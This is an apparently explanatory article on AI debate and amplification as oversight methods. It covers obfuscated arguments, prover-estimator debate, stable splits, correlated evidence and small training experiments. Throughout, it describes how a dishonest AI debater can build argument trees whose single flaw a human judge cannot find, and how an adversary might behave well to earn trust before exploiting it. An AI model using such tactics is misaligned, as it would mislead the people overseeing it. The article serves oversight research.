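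Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the proof contained a mistake, someone would probably have found it, whereas a failure to find the factors is no surprise. But this reply works only if the judge can understand why a search for mistakes would have succeeded and a search for factors would not. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years.

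### Building one from even chances

The same trick works in formal logic at any size. In the earlier example, a debater defended a false statement F by claiming A and "A implies F". If A is as likely to be true as false, the opponent can't tell which of the two claims is false. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using two more such statements, B and C:

1. B implies A.
2. (B implies A) implies A.
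3. C implies (A implies F).
4. (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F).

Claims 1 and 2 together establish A, and claims 3 and 4 establish "A implies F". In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so exactly one of the four claims is false:

| A | The other statement that matters | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
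| True | C is false | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. The debater can keep splitting, and at depth 10 there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance.

The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims that everyone is treating as true and that make a false answer easy to derive.

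### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano noticed the problem in their debates about physics. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. It is unclear at the early branches of these trees which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node.

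Honest arguments could look much the same. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each when less than half expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Another honest tree, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but only one finished branch.

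These trees are evidence that people can construct obfuscated splits on purpose. They don't show how often an expert would fail to find the flaw, and Barnes said in the comments that the group had not tested this systematically.

An honest expert can't always avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument. A physicist may know from experience that one approach will work out neatly and another will get messy. A layperson can't check this knowledge step by step, so the expert has to write a long argument that differs from their own reasoning, and may then be unable to locate an error in it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could check arguments far too long for anyone to write out, but they concluded that people can rely only on arguments short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make the conclusion wrong.

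### The same problem in amplification

Barnes wrote in the same comments that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions beyond the model's ability. Suppose a person divides the numbers below RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and asks the model whether each contains a prime factor. The model answers "no" every time. At least 998 of these answers are correct, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors. Combining the answers gives the conclusion that RSA-2048 is prime, and this wrong answer enters the training data. According to Barnes, it isn't always possible to distinguish such a tree from one with a good split and a correct answer without expanding all of it.

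The usual checks for answerability would pass these subquestions. Their wording is clear, they assume nothing false, and repeated attempts produce the same "no".

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a better check, in which the critic asks a similar question with a known answer. The critic multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the model whether the product has a prime factor in various ranges. If the model answers "no" for a range that contains one of the secret primes, it evidently can't answer questions of this kind. The check works only if the model can't distinguish the planted question from the real one, because otherwise it could answer "I don't know" only to planted questions.

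For some problems, nobody knows how to plant an answer. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, the critic can choose the input first and calculate the output. But if the output must have a particular form, the critic has to search for a suitable input like everyone else. The post therefore leaves open which kinds of question allow this check.

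A reply under the post suggests that giving the critic more time might be enough for many other tasks. Someone looking for the best bridge design will usually find slightly better designs as they work, so a critic with more time can often show that the first design wasn't the best. In factoring, however, the critic has nothing to show until they find a factor.

### Putting a probability on every part

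*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires the critic to identify the false part. The critic, called the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The proposer, called the prover, then has to find a probability that is wrong and say in which direction. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2025, and a revision in July 2026 corrected its definition of stability and its main theorem. A debate goes as follows:

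1. The prover answers the root question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into yes-or-no subquestions.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subquestions. Together with the combining rule, these imply a probability for the question above.
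4. The prover chooses one subquestion, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with the estimator's probability for it.
5. At the last question, a person's judgement takes the place of the implied probability.

In each round, the prover's expected reward is

w × a × (implied probability − stated probability)

where a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The weight w increases from round to round. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more closely its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

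Suppose a dishonest prover says that RSA-2048 is prime. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller prime factor into 100 equally likely ranges and claims that each range is empty. The estimator knows that the factor exists but not where it is, so it gives each range a 1% chance of containing the factor and no chance to all of them being empty. These figures are consistent with its first estimate, that the number is certainly not prime.

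The prover now has to choose a range and say whether 1% is too high or too low. Assume for simplicity that a person can check the range at once and that w is 1. If the prover says "too high", it gains 0.01 when the range is empty and loses 0.99 when it isn't. Its average reward is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too low" also gives an average of zero. To average more than zero, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the factor is.

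The main theorem generalises this. Let d be the depth of the tree, and let ρ be the limit on how sensitive the splits are to errors. A prover that answers everything correctly and uses splits within that limit can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover that lies more often gets less reward.

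There are several reasons why this may be hard to use:

- The rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096.
- The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subquestions, so each extra subquestion makes it at least eight times larger. A question can have only a few parts.
- The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that uses the correct answers to the hard questions, so nobody could actually run it. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one in some other way.
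- The estimator has to know roughly what the prover knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Irving says that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

### Stable and unstable splits

The protocol also gives honest provers little reward for defending some correct arguments. Suppose an honest prover's answer depends on 100 claims, all true. A dishonest estimator says that the answer is wrong and that exactly one claim is false, and gives each claim a 1% chance of being the false one. The honest estimator gave the same probabilities for RSA-2048. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and each is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover gains very little by objecting to any of them.

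The theorem therefore requires honest provers to use *stable* splits, in which small errors in the subanswers have a limited effect on the root answer. Let z be the list of correct subanswers and M the combining rule. Let z′ be a randomly chosen list in which each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε above zero and every way of choosing z′ that meets this condition. The errors may be related to one another in any way, including all happening together.

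Suppose three subclaims are all true, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the rule is that all three must be true, one error is enough to change the result. The errors might never coincide, which would make the result wrong 30% of the time, so ρ is 3. If the rule is a majority vote, it takes at least two errors to change the result. The three error rates add up to 30%, so the result is wrong at most 15% of the time and ρ is 1.5.

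For both rules, when the correct result is "yes", ρ is the number of "yes" answers divided by how many of them would have to be wrong to change the result:

| Rule | Correct "yes" answers | Errors needed to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All must be true | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |
| All must be true | 99 of 99 | 1 | 99 |

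The number of subquestions matters less than how close the result is. A vote of 66 to 33 is nearly as stable as a rule that three claims must all be true, but a vote of 50 to 49 is extremely sensitive.

### Checking one part at random

In 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol that handles the same class of splits. The prover now answers every subquestion, and the agreed combining rule must turn these answers into the one the prover is defending. The critic calculates ρ for the split. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subquestion at random, and the debate continues with that one until it reaches a question a person can judge.

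Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption. If most of the 99 papers don't support it, the prover must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a misdescribed paper. In general, the critic uses the combining rule to calculate the probability of picking each subquestion, rather than picking them all with equal probability. If the prover's current answer is false, the chance of moving to a subquestion with a false answer is always at least 1/ρ.

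The critic only has to understand how the result depends on the subanswers, not which of them are wrong or how likely they are to be wrong. The new protocol also gives a guarantee for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over many questions. Under the new protocol, each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy, so training would have to keep adapting the estimator to the prover.

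A single debate may miss the error. It catches a false root answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debate has to run many times. With 99 subquestions at each split, a depth of 3 and ρ = 4, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and 147 debates catch it at least 90% of the time. This takes 147 human judgements, while judging every leaf of the tree would take 970,299.

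Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. When every split in the tree has a ρ of at least 4, any such protocol needs at least 51 judgements to be right 90% of the time. In the logical construction, both claims must be true at every split, so ρ is 2. At depth 10, ρ^d is 1,024, equal to the number of leaves, so the new protocol saves nothing.

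A prover can also lose when its answer is true. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, the claim that a majority support it is correct, but ρ is 50 and the critic can reject the split. Li, Xun and colleagues consider this reasonable when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. The same rule would be a poor one for mathematics, where a proof often depends on every step.

### Does this solve the problem?

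Barnes was impressed by the technical work in 2025 but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title a bit misleading. A judge could always stop dishonest debaters by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and easily undermined, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

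She suggested that the problem may be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. Perhaps the honest debaters in her physics experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But there are probably exceptions. For example, a model that learned to translate without ever seeing a translation might translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument for its translation that a person could check.

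A protocol might be able to detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained the flaw if there was one. Mathematicians can quickly judge many lemmas about primality testing, but they can't tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept some long, unstable arguments that existing protocols have to reject.

Irving agreed with Barnes and added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that the field needed data sets designed to reveal it. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, before a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could then present a valid proof that differs from the textbook's. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as reaching the correct answer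 very reliably, rather than a small improvement over a baseline.

### Evidence that fails together

The first version of the prover-estimator paper also described making splits more stable by gathering several independent pieces of evidence for a claim and taking a majority vote. If each of 25 pieces has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about once in six million cases.

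*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) shows what happens if the pieces share a hidden weakness. Suppose all 25 rely on the same data set and are wrong only if it is faulty, which has a probability of 10%. Each piece still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But they all fail together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are.

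Even a slight correlation limits the value of more evidence. If n pieces have a correlation of c between each pair of errors, they reduce the random variation in the vote only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent pieces would. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand pieces are worth about 91, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100.

The post presents this as a more precise account of a known problem, since the 2025 paper had already said that its protocol can't check independence. The July 2026 revision leaves out the voting method, and its definition of stability allows errors to coincide in any way, so the argument doesn't refute the revised theorem. The argument still means that a proposer can't make a doubtful claim reliable just by adding more evidence from the same source.

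One partial remedy is to estimate the correlation from the prover's past debates and calculate the worst failure rate that correlation allows. However, a patient adversary could behave well until it had a good record. An adversary also chooses which hidden weakness its pieces of evidence share, and a critic may not know where to look for it.

### An attempt to train the two sides

In Guan and Hou's June 2026 experiments, the prover and estimator began as copies of the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

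Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. The estimator learned after every round by comparing its probabilities with the larger models' verdicts. The prover learned after every fifth round from rewards for exposing wrong probabilities and reaching correct answers.

The estimator improved at most slightly early on, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou also trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

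Guan and Hou conclude that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving it no useful information. Their measurements support the second better. The prover had only about 20 updates in 100 rounds and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model, so it is unlikely to have learned a new way to exploit the estimator.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from them, but say the failure doesn't refute the theory. With such small models and so little training, the experiments can't separate that explanation from a lack of ability. The experiments also used shallow trees, which leave little room for obfuscation. But the estimator learned very little even though it had the larger models' verdicts on individual subclaims to learn from, which people couldn't provide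 for truly hard questions.

### Choosing splits that tolerate errors

If two splits are both sufficient and their subquestions are equally answerable, a critic should prefer the one whose result is less likely to change if a few subanswers are wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the critic can count how many subanswers would have to be wrong to change the result. If one wrong subanswer is enough and there are many subanswers, the critic can ask for another split, perhaps one with several separate lines of evidence. The critic should then ask what single mistake would undermine most of those lines, because ten papers that use the same data may amount to only one piece of evidence.

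For a numerical question, the critic can change the subanswers slightly and recalculate. In the frog example, if the body volume is 10% too high and the mean cell volume 10% too low, correcting them lowers the count from 25 million cells to about 20.5 million. The claim that the frog has more than 20 million cells holds if both subanswers are off by 10%, but not if they are off by 15%. Even if both subanswers are exact, the claim is false if cells make up only 70% of the body. A split can tolerate errors in its subanswers and still omit something that matters, so this check doesn't replace the test for sufficiency.

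Some good arguments have no stable version. For mathematical steps, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring a proof that Lean can check and using debate only for less exact claims. A single error would invalidate a long proof, but a computer can check every step.

For a long argument that no computer can check, a critic could test whether the proposer would notice a mistake. The critic would make one step false, give the altered argument to fresh copies of the proposer, and ask which step is wrong. If the copies usually find the altered step, the proposer's failure to find a flaw in the original is some evidence that there isn't one. If they do no better than guessing, the proposer's confidence in the original is very weak evidence that it is sound. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the critic may not know how to make such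 mistakes for a question like what the factors of RSA-2048 are.
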